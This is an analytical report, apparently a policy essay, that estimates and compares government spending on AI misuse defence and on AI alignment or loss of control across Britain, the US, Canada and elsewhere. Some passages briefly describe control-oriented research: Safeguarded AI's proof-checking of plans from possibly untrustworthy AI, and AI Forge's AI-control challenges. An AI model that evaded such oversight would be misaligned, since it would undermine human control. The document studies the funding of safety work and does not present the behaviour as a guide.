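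Safeguarded AI tries to replace trust in an AI system with mathematical proof. If an AI were going to help run an electricity grid, for example, people would first build a mathematical model of the grid and write down what must never happen, such as a blackout at a hospital. The AI would then propose a way of running the grid, along with a proof that none of the forbidden outcomes can occur within the model. A separate program would check the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and reject any plan that failed. In principle, this works even if the AI's goals are bad, because nobody has to believe its claims.

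The method's main weakness is its model of the world. A proof about a simplified grid doesn't rule out failures that the model leaves out, and a whole society would be vastly harder to model than a grid. Someone who thinks the method could still work for very capable AI would count all £59 million as alignment research, while a sceptic might see it as good engineering for power stations and factories and put it in the wide level.

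It seems right to count the programme, because it aims to get useful work from AI systems that might not be trustworthy, which is close to the first of the Alignment Project's two questions. When ARIA joined the Alignment Project, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist there, described the two as complementary and hoped for "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances for advanced AI systems". But because the programme is so much larger than the others, totals should appear both with and without it.

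The £59 million is the budget for the whole programme, so if the programme lasts three to five years, the average is between £11.8 million and £19.7 million a year. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed the programme's funding as open in late September 2026, so ARIA had probably not committed the full amount. It is unclear whether ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project came out of the £59 million. If it did, adding the two programmes' budgets together would count that contribution twice.

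### Canada's research programme

The Canadian government agreed to give CIFAR C$27 million for AI safety research between November 2024 and March 2029, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database. That averages about C$6.1 million a year, or £3.3 million. The C$27 million is easy to confuse with the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is worth nearly twice as much. The CIFAR grant presumably comes out of the C$50 million that Canada promised for its AI Safety Institute, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

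Canada provides a small part of the Alignment Project's funding. Four projects receive C$165,000 each for one year, or C$660,000 in total (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Funding all four for a second year would bring the total to C$1.32 million, which is more than Canada's C$1 million limit, so some projects will end after a year unless the limit rises.

The rest of the programme is all AI safety in the Canadian government's sense, but much of it has little to do with alignment. In June 2025, CIFAR gave ten "Catalyst" projects C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Later that year it set up research networks on fake evidence in court cases and on AI's unequal treatment of different languages. In March 2026, it announced over C$1 million more for "sociotechnical" projects, including one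 on the accuracy of online information and people's understanding of AI.

The three rounds of project grants total roughly C$2.66 million. Alignment research makes up 25% of this if only the four Alignment Project grants are counted, and 62% if the ten Catalyst projects are counted too, which is surely too generous. If the whole C$27 million is split in the same proportions, Canada spends between £0.8 million and £2.1 million a year on alignment research. Including the networks would lower both figures.

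### AI Forge

In July 2025, a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project, the White House called for similar research funding in its AI Action Plan. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university research outside medicine, announced the result, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026. They developed it with CAISI's help.

To choose the topics, the agencies brought together leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges under the headings of interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness.

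DARPA describes the control heading more clearly here than in the later call to universities. Researchers must produce strong evidence that a model stays within set limits, and prepare ways to keep "meaningful human control" over more capable future models. That is a central concern of alignment research, so interpretability and control both count mainly as alignment work. Robustness work mostly protects against people, though some of the military work may resemble SABER, where the AI is the target of the attack.

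Neither the DARPA nor the NSF announcement includes a budget or lists any winning projects. The June document was a request for information from universities about what they could do, and it committed no money. The funding will come through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies, run by a non-profit. The agencies planned to launch the forum in the summer of 2026 and to revise the list of challenges every six months, so the share of funding for each heading could change during the programme.

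Even a budget of $15 million a year for AI Forge would exceed the most that governments can have put into the Alignment Project per year, averaged over two years. But AI Forge's public money may be just as hard to separate from private money as the Alignment Project's. The agencies want the forum to use computing power and models from the leading AI companies, and companies will help "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. An announced total could therefore include free access to a commercial model, valued at several million dollars. CAISI's budget would also exclude any money from DARPA or NSF, even though CAISI is helping with the programme.

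The NSF had already awarded about $10.9 million in 2023 under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme covered the safety of any system that learns from data, including language models, robots and self-driving cars. The total therefore includes private money and research other than alignment, so it can't be used directly as a measure of public spending on alignment.

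### EU funding

The European Union funds most of its research through Horizon Europe, a programme worth more than €90 billion over 2021 to 2027. Its AI funding calls tend to focus on "trustworthy" AI, a term that covers privacy, fairness and reliable software as well as alignment. A reliable estimate of alignment spending requires reading the individual project descriptions, because counting by call title would greatly overstate the total and searching for "alignment" would miss relevant projects.

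In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. This tender does separate the risks, and one of its six parts covers loss of control. The contracts are meant to help the Commission enforce its rules on AI companies, so they are closer to the testing that AI institutes do than to research grants. They would belong in the middle level, along with the AI Office's budget.

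### The annual total

Yearly funding for the British and Canadian programmes can be estimated with some assumptions. The table spreads funding for the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund over two financial years. It subtracts Canada's C$1 million from the Alignment Project because the Canadian row already includes it, and it leaves out the Systemic AI Safety grants.

| Public money for alignment research, a year | Low | High |
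|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £0.0m | £10.4m |
| Challenge Fund | £0.6m | £1.9m |
| Safeguarded AI | £11.8m | £19.7m |
| Canada's programme | £0.8m | £2.1m |
| Total | £13.2m | £34.1m |
| Total without Safeguarded AI | £1.4m | £14.4m |

The first row shows zero because no amount has been published for any British or Australian contribution. If the public share were £11 million, which is a guess, the figure would be about £5 million a year.

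Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy, its main funder, gave about $12 million (around £9 million) to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. If Safeguarded AI is excluded, the published figures don't show whether the British and Canadian governments together spend more than that on alignment grants.

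## What do official budget figures leave out or mix together?

Official budget figures miss money on both sides of the comparison. The US government's yearly report on computing research has a category for cybersecurity but none for alignment. This hides alignment spending and makes the ratio of misuse defence to alignment research look too high. Classified budgets probably have the opposite effect, because they are likely to include far more cyber defence than alignment research. Nobody outside government can measure either error, so it would be wrong to assume they cancel out.

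### No category for alignment

US agencies sort their computing research into 12 areas for an annual report to Congress. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), puts the FY2026 request at $7.8 billion. AI accounts for $2.8 billion, which includes AI work that agencies do under the other 11 areas. The request for the combined cybersecurity and privacy area is $502.9 million.

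| $ million | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 11,218 | 11,631 | 7,832 |
| AI area | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI work in other areas | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 746 | 834 | 503 |
| Part of cybersecurity also counted as AI | 151 | 200 | 66 |

The AI area probably includes some alignment research. One of its six themes, the security and resilience of AI systems, covers "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", defences against AI-driven cyber threats, and protection against people who tamper with models. The theme therefore includes both alignment research and misuse defence, and the council doesn't publish an amount for the theme.

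Even one percent of the AI area is $18 million, nearly twice what Congress gives CAISI. Suppose agencies spent that much on alignment and the same amount on AI-driven cyber threats. Adding $18 million to each side would cut the invented country's ratio from 6 ($60 million of misuse defence to $10 million of alignment research) to 2.8.

The table's last row covers cybersecurity research that helps to advance AI, whoever the attacker is, so it doesn't measure defence against AI-enabled attacks. Agencies also seem to apply the category differently. The Department of Homeland Security counted 84% of the cybersecurity research funding it requested as AI work, while DARPA, which had just run AIxCC, counted none. DARPA may have put all such work in the AI area instead. ARPA-H reported exactly $20.0 million in FY2024, the size of its commitment to AIxCC, but this could be a coincidence.

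### Late figures

The council published these figures in May 2026, a year after the president sent the request to Congress and seven months into the fiscal year they cover. The previous edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), came out about a month into its fiscal year.

By May 2026, better figures were available for some agencies. In April, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a list of military research budgets, had given DARPA's enacted FY2026 funding. The council still published requested amounts, with a footnote saying they might not match final spending.

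The apparent cuts are hard to interpret because they compare enacted budgets with requests. Cybersecurity research seems to fall by 40% between FY2025 and FY2026, but the FY2025 figure is based on what Congress enacted and the FY2026 figure is a request. The National Science and Technology Council attributes part of the fall to this difference, since agencies tend to spend more than the president requests in his priority fields. Dividing the requested $503 million by an enacted alignment figure would therefore probably give a ratio that is too low.

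Official figures can also omit whole programmes because they lag behind spending decisions. A British table compiled in September 2026 would have missed the October Budget, which gave much more new money to biosecurity and cybersecurity than to loss of control. The table would therefore have shown a smaller gap than the one that followed the Budget.

### Money from a separate law

In 2025 Congress gave the military extra money through budget reconciliation, a procedure separate from the yearly spending bills. The Pentagon's FY2026 cyber budget leaves this money out, according to GovWin's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights*. The omission affects the figures for the research accounts of US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations.

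| Cyber Command research | $ million |
|---|---|
| FY2026, yearly spending bill | 886 |
| FY2026, separate law (planned) | 837 |
| FY2026, total | 1,723 |
| FY2027, request | 1,782 |

Against the yearly bill alone, the FY2027 request doubles Cyber Command's research funding. Against the full total, it adds 3%.

Perhaps $0.8 billion of the $5.4 billion rise in the military's total cyber request is Cyber Command research that the separate law had been funding. Leaving out money from that law understates spending on misuse defence in FY2026 and overstates its growth in FY2027.

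### What is still traceable at DARPA

In FY2026 DARPA replaced 13 research budget lines with eight new ones. The Department of War lists FY2025 spending for the old lines and leaves later years blank. DARPA's total budget rose over the same period, from $4.4 billion to $4.8 billion.

Yearly totals for DARPA's Information and Communications Technology budget line, which seems to have paid for AIxCC, can mislead an outsider. HigherGov's figures show that the line received $371 million in 2014, the first year listed, and peaked at $464 million in 2022. The FY2026 request is zero, but that does not mean DARPA has abandoned the subject.

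HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* describes a budget line that appears to be one of the accounts that took over the work. This line combines AI and cybersecurity with materials, electronics and quantum technology. It has $1,568 million in FY2026, 4.4 times what the old line spent the year before. Treating it as the old line's successor would make spending appear to have risen sharply rather than collapsed.

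The council's subject totals avoid both mistakes, because DARPA reports them by topic whatever the accounts are called.

| $ million | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old budget line | 318 | 353 | 0 |
| DARPA cybersecurity research | 185 | 262 | 196 |
| DARPA AI research | 322 | 324 | 242 |

The last two rows show estimates for FY2025 and requests for FY2026. Both rows fall by about a quarter between the two years, far less than the old budget line suggests. That line was never a complete record. Spending under it in FY2025 was $353 million, including money for quantum computing, while DARPA's cybersecurity and AI research came to $586 million.

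Individual programmes are harder to trace. HigherGov lists automated bug-finding and the robustness of battlefield AI, almost certainly AIxCC and SABER, under the same project within the old budget line. The project's description shows that it included both kinds of work, but only a breakdown below project level would show how much each received.

### Classified programmes

Classified programmes make up $37.2 billion of the $210.4 billion military research budget for FY2026, or nearly 18%. The true share is probably higher, because some budget lines with ordinary names also include classified projects.

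Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* identifies a classified DARPA project, DAT-06, with an FY2026 request of $974 million. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* puts the request for the whole budget line at $1,733 million, so more than half of it was for a project with no public description. One percent of the DAT-06 request would be about as much as CAISI's yearly appropriation.

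Secrecy extends well beyond research. According to GovWin, the Pentagon publishes only the most basic details of 50% to 60% of its IT budget, and classified cyber spending appears only as a total.

Military and intelligence agencies have defended networks for decades, and much less of their work concerns AI systems that escape control. Their undisclosed spending, if it belongs in either category, is therefore probably mostly for misuse defences. If so, public figures understate the ratio of misuse to alignment spending. Some classified work could help with both risks, such as the National Security Agency tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, which an executive order set up in June 2026.

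### Plans and spending in Britain

The British figures have a different problem, because they are plans for UK AISI's spending, published years in advance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) calls the figures in its research plans up to 2029/30 "a guide" that will not necessarily match actual spending. The department wants to be able to move money between years, reuse unspent funds, and cut work that performs poorly.

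| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

The flat £60 million reflects a plan to maintain the institute's existing operations, and the October 2026 Budget superseded that plan within a year. If UK AISI spent 10% less than planned in 2026/27, it would spend £6 million less. Loss-of-control work would account for £1.5 million to £3 million of that, on the rough estimate that it takes a quarter to a half of the budget. The planned figures would therefore overstate alignment spending and understate the ratio of misuse to alignment spending.

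The plan also omits £3.1 billion of the department's £58.5 billion for the four years from 2026/27, because officials had not settled that part. This is almost 13 times UK AISI's planned funding for those years, and any of it could go to AI security or alignment. The table also has no AI line for UK Research and Innovation, where even 0.1% of the £8.8 billion budget for 2025/26 would be nearly £9 million.

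In the American figures, actual spending also differs from the budget. Congress approved $365 million for DARPA's old Information and Communications Technology line in FY2025, and DARPA spent $353 million, 3% less. That difference is small compared with the errors from unclear categories.

### Free computing and borrowed staff

An analyst could easily mistake AI companies' computing credits for public money. Including OpenAI's and Anthropic's support could more than double the figure for Britain's National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project were worth far less, so counting both would sharply raise the ratio of misuse-defence to alignment spending. The companies also presumably value their credits at the prices ordinary customers pay, which may be well above what the computing costs them.

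Budget figures leave out help that the government gets for free. DARPA's *AIxCC* describes AI companies making their technology and expertise available to contestants. A company engineer who spends a week helping a team costs the government nothing, even if the help is worth more than a small grant.

Governments also give researchers free time on their own supercomputers. The US request for FY2026 includes $1,430 million for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications. If an alignment researcher uses one of these machines for free, part of the cost of that research is in this total. Alignment experiments on large models need far more computing than buying vaccines does, so leaving this support out of alignment spending probably makes the gap look too large.

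Borrowed staff cause a similar error. CAISI works through a taskforce of several agencies, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). When an agency lends someone to CAISI but keeps paying them, the salary stays in the lender's budget. It is unclear how many people CAISI borrows. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year each, ten would cost $3.5 million, more than a third of CAISI's appropriation. Most would probably come from security agencies to work on misuse, so leaving out their salaries makes the ratio of misuse to alignment spending too low.

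### Money counted twice

The American computing report includes $65.6 million under both cybersecurity and AI. The council explains the overlap, but adding the $502.9 million for cybersecurity to the $2.8 billion for AI still counts that money twice.

Double counting is more common when money passes through several organisations. In Canada, the national research council for science and engineering and the signals-intelligence agency jointly fund projects worth several million dollars each on robust, secure and safe AI. If both report a project's full value, it is counted twice. Britain planned to contribute £2.7 billion to EU programmes in 2025/26, mostly for research, and an analyst who adds British and EU research budgets will count that contribution in both.

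Double counting can affect either side, but it is especially likely with alignment grants because several governments and charities often share the cost of a small project. Counting those grants twice makes the ratio of misuse-defence spending to alignment spending too low.

### New names for old work

Forecast International traces DAT-06, a $974 million DARPA project, to NET-06, a classified project in a budget line called Network-Centric Warfare Technology. Because DAT-06's own budget for the two previous years is zero, a count of "new" defence programmes in FY2026 would include it even if DARPA's staff were doing the same work as the year before.

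Broad labels can also make spending on misuse defences look larger than it is. Italy's 2025 AI law set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the Paris Peace Forum points out that the money goes to companies as venture capital. Some of them may sell security products, though counting the full amount as misuse defence would make Italy's ratio of misuse to alignment spending very high.

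Such labels push the ratio towards whatever they emphasise, unless analysts can code the money by the work done.

### China

China publishes national totals for science and defence, but they are far too broad for this comparison. The defence budget comes with very little breakdown. Local governments fund most public science, so a researcher would have to read provincial and city budgets as well as the central one.

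More information is available on research grants. The National Natural Science Foundation of China publishes its calls for proposals, usually with the size of the grants. Chinese scientists often name the grants that supported their published alignment work, so someone could compile a partial list from these acknowledgements. It would miss classified work, routine testing and laboratories' core funding. China's counterpart to the AI institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations, so its members' budgets would not show how much they spend on its work.

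The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a programme for AI *anquan* could be about hackers, censorship, loss of control or all three, and only the project description can show which.

The Paris Peace Forum describes public funding for AI and cybersecurity research in the G7 countries and the EU, but not in China. A comparison of governments should therefore list China's spending as unknown. Recording its alignment spending as zero without evidence would make its ratio of misuse-defence spending to alignment spending infinite.

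### What better measurement would need

The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, a French research centre, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and concluded that there is no shared overview of what each funder supports. The Forum, which brings together governments, companies and charities, proposes a joint roadmap for research on AI and cyberattacks. Funders and researchers would agree on priorities and then try to match money to them. The Forum planned to present the first results in November 2026.

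This would help funders avoid paying for the same work twice, but it would be a poor measure of public spending. Participation is voluntary, the roadmap covers cybersecurity but not biology, and its purpose is to influence future grants. The Forum's own figures show how hard the spending is to count. Its chart of charitable funding puts cumulative grants, five-year pledges and single calls side by side, with a warning that they aren't comparable. The Forum also claims that the world invests $400 in advancing AI for every $1 that charities give to AI safety and security research, but the amounts in its notes, hundreds of billions of dollars and about $200 million, imply a ratio of at least 500 to 1. Neither ratio includes government spending on safety.

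A budget tag would be more direct. Each agency would report how much it spends on alignment research and on defence against AI misuse. The United States already does something similar for wireless technology. The computing report has a separate table for advanced wireless research, which accounts for $174 million of the $572 million requested for communication networks. Adding two more tables would be fairly easy. For mixed programmes, agencies could give two totals, as Sell and Watson did for biodefence.

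Agencies would apply a tag themselves, and the differences between Homeland Security and DARPA suggest that they would do so inconsistently. Officials would also have a reason to choose whichever label the president favoured. A tag in the computing report would leave out vaccines and DNA screening, so health agencies would need one too.

A database of individual grants would let outsiders check how grants are labelled. Canada's public database already gives the recipient, value and dates of each grant. The US National Science Foundation requested $412 million for AI research, which would pay for about 800 grants if the average grant were $500,000. Two people could read that many summaries in a few weeks. They should first classify each grant separately, to see how often they disagree. But a grant database would leave out government salaries and in-house testing, which make up most of an AI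 institute's spending. It would also need to record where each grant's money originally came from, to prevent double counting.

The US Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office can examine records that the public can't, sometimes including secret ones. But they work slowly and usually look at a subject only once, so an audit would not produce yearly figures.

The best approach is probably for agencies to label their programmes every year and for auditors to check the labels occasionally. A random sample of 100 programmes would be enough to show how often agencies used the wrong label, to within about ten percentage points.

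## How large is the gap?

The size of the gap depends mostly on what an analyst counts. Depending on the count, the United States may spend less on defence against AI misuse than on loss of control, or several hundred times as much. The comparison is fairer for Britain, which spent roughly equal amounts on the two risks in 2025/26. Its October 2026 Budget gives more new money to misuse defence than to loss of control, about four or five times as much if programmes that also serve other purposes are counted in full.

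All these comparisons use the same ratio:

R = M / L

where M is a year's public spending on misuse defence and L is a year's public spending on loss of control. If R is 5, misuse gets five dollars for every dollar that goes to loss of control. If R is below 1, loss of control gets more. The lowest value of R comes from dividing the smallest defensible M by the largest defensible L, and the highest from doing the reverse.

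### The American figures

FY2026 is the best year to use because the FY2027 figures are still mostly requests. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last five of its FY2027 spending bills until November 16.

| Item | Amount | Year and status | Per year | Side and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC | $30.9m–$50.9m | FY2024–FY2025, mostly spent | $15.5m–$25.5m | Misuse, narrow or middle |
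| Nuclear agency's AI tests | $37m | FY2025, requested | $0–$37m | Misuse, narrow |
| DNA screening | No separate amount | None | About $0 | Misuse, middle |
| ASPR | $3.69bn | FY2026, enacted | $3.69bn | Misuse, wide |
| Civilian cybersecurity | $12.5bn | FY2026, estimated | $12.5bn | Misuse, wide |
| Military cybersecurity | $9.1bn | FY2026, requested | $9.1bn | Misuse, wide |
| AI Forge | Not published | Announced June 2026 | Unknown | Loss of control, narrow |
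| NSF safety grants | $10.9m | Awarded in 2023 | $0–$3.6m | Loss of control, narrow |
| CAISI | Up to $10m | FY2026, enacted | $10m | Loss of control, middle |
| CAISI's loan | $10m | FY2025–FY2026, loan | $0–$5m | Loss of control, middle |
| All NIST work on AI | At least $55m | FY2026, enacted | $55m | Loss of control, wide |
| All federal AI research | $2.8bn | FY2026, requested | $2.8bn | Loss of control, wide (ceiling) |

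Three of these amounts cover more than one year. AIxCC's public cost was $30.9 million to $50.9 million over two years, or $15.5 million to $25.5 million a year. CAISI's $10 million loan comes to $5 million a year if spread evenly over two years. The NSF grants come to $3.6 million a year, assuming they last three years, and only part of that was public money for alignment.

AIxCC ended before FY2026 began, so its yearly average covers FY2024 and FY2025. This makes little difference to a comparison with CAISI, which received $10 million each year from FY2024 to FY2026.

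ASPR's money is general spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 LHHS Bill Summary* describes its purpose as preparing for the "health consequences of bioterrorism and other public health emergencies". The civilian cybersecurity figure comes from a table in *Management* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget by the White House budget office (OMB). The table covers only civilian agencies, so adding the military figure doesn't count anything twice. The choice of year makes little difference, since GovWin puts the FY2027 request just $58 million below the FY2025 level.

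### The British figures

The British table shows spending before the October 2026 Budget. The published summaries of that Budget don't specify how many years its new money covers, so adding it to a yearly table would require another assumption.

| Item | Amount | Year and status | Per year | Side and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund, misuse share | £1.25m–£5m | Announced 2025 | £0.6m–£2.5m | Misuse, narrow |
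| Biological security | £1.5bn | 2023, rounded estimate | £1.5bn | Misuse, wide |
| Challenge Fund, alignment share | £0–£3.75m | Announced 2025 | £0–£1.9m | Loss of control, narrow |
| Alignment Project, public share without Canada | £0–£20.9m | Awarded by 2026 | £0–£10.4m | Loss of control, narrow |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Announced 2024, planned | £11.8m–£19.7m | Loss of control, narrow |
| UK AISI | £66m | 2025/26, planned | £66m | Loss of control, middle |
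| Systemic AI Safety grants | Up to £4m | Awarded | Up to £4m | Loss of control, wide |

The two grant funds are spread over two years and Safeguarded AI over three to five. The Systemic AI Safety grants are all counted in one year, which is the most they could add to any single year.

The Challenge Fund appears on both sides because its division between them is uncertain.

The table leaves out two large amounts. The British government's total spending on cybersecurity would raise M at the wide level, and some of UK Research and Innovation's spending on AI research would raise L.

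### The lowest and highest ratios

At the middle level, M is the sum of AI-specific and related spending, and L includes the AI institute's whole budget. Only the wide level includes ordinary cybersecurity. Counting all ordinary cybersecurity as "related" to AI would make the middle result roughly the same as the wide one.

| | M, per year | L, per year | Lowest R | Highest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
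| US, narrow | $0–$62.5m | $0–$3.6m | 0 | No limit |
| US, middle | $15.5m–$62.5m | $10m–$18.6m | 0.8 | 6 |
| US, wide | $25.3bn–$34.8bn | $55m–$2.8bn | 9 | 630 |
| UK, narrow | £0.6m–£2.5m | £11.8m–£32.0m | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| UK, middle | £0.6m–£2.5m | £77.8m–£98.0m | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| UK, wide | £1.5bn | £77.8m–£102m | 15 | 19 |

The narrow ratio for the United States is useless because it could be zero or have no upper limit. M is zero, and so is the ratio, if AIxCC counts as related spending and the nuclear agency never got its $37 million. L is zero if none of the NSF grants were for alignment and AI Forge has not yet paid for anything, and the ratio grows without limit as L approaches zero.

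In the United States, general spending on biodefence and cybersecurity is at least nine times spending on loss of control, even if all federal AI research is counted as work on loss of control. That assumption is far too generous, since most of the research is about making AI more useful. A more realistic guess for L is about $306 million, or one-sixth of the $1.8 billion AI area, because one of the area's six themes is the security and resilience of AI systems. The wide ratio is then at least 83. The lower estimate of M covers ASPR, civilian cybersecurity and military cybersecurity, while the higher one also includes the other health agencies' countermeasures and the military's cyber operations and research.

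The British wide range of 15 to 19 looks precise only because few figures went into it. If 1% of UK Research and Innovation's £8.8 billion went to research on reliable or secure AI, L would rise by £88 million and the ratio would fall to 8 or 9. Adding a total for cybersecurity spending would raise the ratio again by an unknown amount.

The British middle ratio is tiny because it counts all of UK AISI's budget as spending on loss of control, although at least half of the institute's work is probably on other things, mainly misuse. The American middle ratio has the same flaw, but CAISI's budget is so small that spending on AIxCC alone roughly matches it.

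### Two examples that point in opposite directions

Anyone who wants to show that governments neglect loss of control can divide ASPR's $3.69 billion by CAISI's $11 million. The result is about 335 to 1. (With the $10 million in the appropriation, the ratio is 369.)

Neither budget in this calculation measures the right spending. Congress didn't provide ASPR's money because of AI, and loss of control probably accounts for at most an eighth of CAISI's work. Counting only an eighth of CAISI's $10 million raises the ratio to about 2,950, while counting only the part of ASPR's budget that Congress clearly provided for AI-enabled biological threats lowers it to zero.

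The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in CAISI's budget, which the FY2027 request would raise from $11 million to $28 million. That $17 million increase alone would cut the ratio from 335 to 132, although it is less than 0.5% of ASPR's budget. ASPR's budget would have to fall by more than $2 billion to have the same effect.

Someone who wants to show the opposite can compare Britain's £5 million Challenge Fund with its £27 million Alignment Project. On that comparison, alignment gets about five times as much.

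This comparison is better in one way, because both are research grant schemes that UK AISI announced within five months of each other. But perhaps only £1.25 million of the Challenge Fund is for misuse, which would lower the ratio to 0.05. The ratio rises to 0.45 if all £5 million of the Challenge Fund counts as misuse defence and the public share of the £27 million is £11 million, which is a guess. Alignment gets more money than misuse defence under all of these assumptions.

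Britain does most of its AI-specific work on misuse inside UK AISI, where staff test models for hacking and weapons knowledge, and funds little of it through grants. Alignment research suits grants much better, because mathematicians and computer scientists can do it at their own universities without secret information. Comparing grants alone therefore makes alignment's share of spending look too large, while comparing vaccine stockpiles with a small testing office does the same for misuse.

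### The closest to like for like

A fair comparison would use money from one government in one year, at the same stage of the budget, and count only spending with AI as its stated reason. British spending in 2025/26 comes closest, if UK AISI's £66 million is divided between the risks.

On the rough estimate that loss of control takes a quarter to a half of the institute's work, it gets £16.5 million to £33 million, and the other £33 million to £49.5 million goes mostly to misuse. Safeguarded AI and the public part of the Alignment Project then go on the loss-of-control side:

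- Lowest: £33m / (£33m + £19.7m + £10.4m) = 0.5
- Highest: £49.5m / (£16.5m + £11.8m) = 1.7

So Britain was spending between half and nearly twice as much on misuse as on loss of control. The upper figure is slightly too high because it counts the institute's studies of how AI influences people as misuse work. Both lines exclude the Challenge Fund because it presumably comes out of the institute's budget.

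Safeguarded AI makes a real difference here, since leaving it out would change the range to 0.8 to 3.

The October 2026 Budget allows a second comparison, this time of new money only. It gave £295 million to the AI biosecurity initiative and two cyber-defence programmes, £40 million to the unit for rogue AI agents, and £120 million to UK AISI. If all of these cover the same number of years, the number doesn't matter, because it cancels out. Dividing the institute's £120 million as before gives:

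- Lowest: (£295m + £60m) / (£40m + £60m) = 3.6
- Highest: (£295m + £90m) / (£40m + £30m) = 5.5

That clearly favours misuse defences, but the result depends on counting the £295 million in full. All three programmes also serve other purposes, and excluding these programmes, as Sell and Watson's strict count of biodefence would, gives a range of 0.6 to 1.3.

If the biosecurity initiative's new £165 million were spread evenly over three years, it would add £55 million a year to M. The UK's highest narrow ratio would then rise from 0.2 to 4.9.

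The closest American comparison is between the $29.5 million in AIxCC prizes and the $10.9 million in NSF grants, a ratio of 2.7. Both figures are programme totals, and both programmes paid outside researchers to work on a problem involving AI. If only half of the NSF money was public money for alignment, the ratio would be 5.4. The two programmes were chosen mainly because their totals are publicly available, so the ratio is weak evidence about American spending as a whole.

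### Which choices change the result most?

To see how much each choice matters, it helps to start with a careless calculation and correct one thing at a time.

The careless version of the American comparison counts ASPR, the nuclear agency's $37 million request, the lower figure for AIxCC and half of the AI companies' $1.05 million in credits as misuse spending, for a total of $3,746 million. That is 134 times CAISI's FY2027 request of $28 million.

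The careless estimate for Britain divides £1,502.5 million (biological security plus half of the Challenge Fund) by £94.3 million (UK AISI's budget, half of the Alignment Project's full £27 million, and a quarter of Safeguarded AI's £59 million). Adding the grant funds to the institute's budget assumes that they are separate, which may not be true.

| Change | US ratio | UK ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 16 |
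| Drop general biodefence | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Divide the institutes' budgets | 1,070 | 27 |
| Remove private money | 134 | 17 |
| Use enacted sums in place of requests | 371 | No change |
| All four | 15 | 0.8 |

Excluding general biodefence changes the result by far the most. It reduces the American ratio by a factor of about 70 and the British ratio by a factor of about 600.

The second change is to divide the institutes' budgets. Three-eighths of CAISI's budget counts as misuse defence, one-eighth as loss of control, and the rest as neither. For UK AISI, four-sevenths counts as misuse defence and three-sevenths as loss of control. The American ratio rises eightfold, almost entirely because L, the spending counted as loss of control, falls from $28 million to $3.5 million.

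Excluding private money hardly changes the gap at this scale, though it makes more difference when only grants are compared. For the Alignment Project, it means counting £11 million, a guess at the public share, instead of the full £27 million.

Replacing requested sums with enacted ones nearly triples the American ratio, because it cuts CAISI's budget from $28 million to $10 million. If general biodefence is already excluded, the same correction lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6, because removing the nuclear agency's $37 million slightly more than offsets the effect of CAISI's smaller budget. The British figures are plans with no separate request stage, so they can't be corrected until the government publishes what it actually spent.

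After all four corrections, misuse gets about 15 times as much government funding as loss of control in the United States. This ratio is too fragile to quote by itself because it compares $19.2 million for misuse with only $1.25 million for loss of control, and it leaves out AI Forge, whose budget is unknown. If AI Forge spent $15 million a year on alignment, an ordinary amount for one programme, the ratio would fall to 1.2.

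Congress could also change the ratio by giving CAISI more money. Slides by Gates and Szakal of NIST show that the House version of the FY2027 bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, close to the $729 million requested, but they don't show how much of that would go to CAISI.

A larger increase is possible later. House Republicans hoped to pass a broad AI bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill, which Jay Obernolte co-wrote, would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Roll Call reports that Brian Babin, who chairs the science committee, also wanted to raise the $20 million a year in Obernolte's narrower bill. If CAISI received $100 million a year and divided its work the same way, it would spend $12.5 million a year on loss of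 control, and the corrected American ratio would fall from 15 to about 4.

### Published estimates

The best-known ratios in public arguments usually divide military or commercial spending by spending on AI safety, so they come out much higher than a ratio of misuse spending to loss-of-control spending would.

One example is the "Statement on AI Inconsistency", which compares about $800 billion a year of US military spending with "less than $0.1 billion" on AI alignment and safety, a ratio of 8,000. The statement appears in *A better statement on AI risk*, a post by a forum user who hoped an established organisation would publish it and experts would sign it.

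The $800 billion figure is rounded from $820 billion for 2024 and covers all military spending. Very little of it goes to defence against AI misuse. In the FY2027 request, all cyber activities account for $20.5 billion of about $1.45 trillion, or 1.4%.

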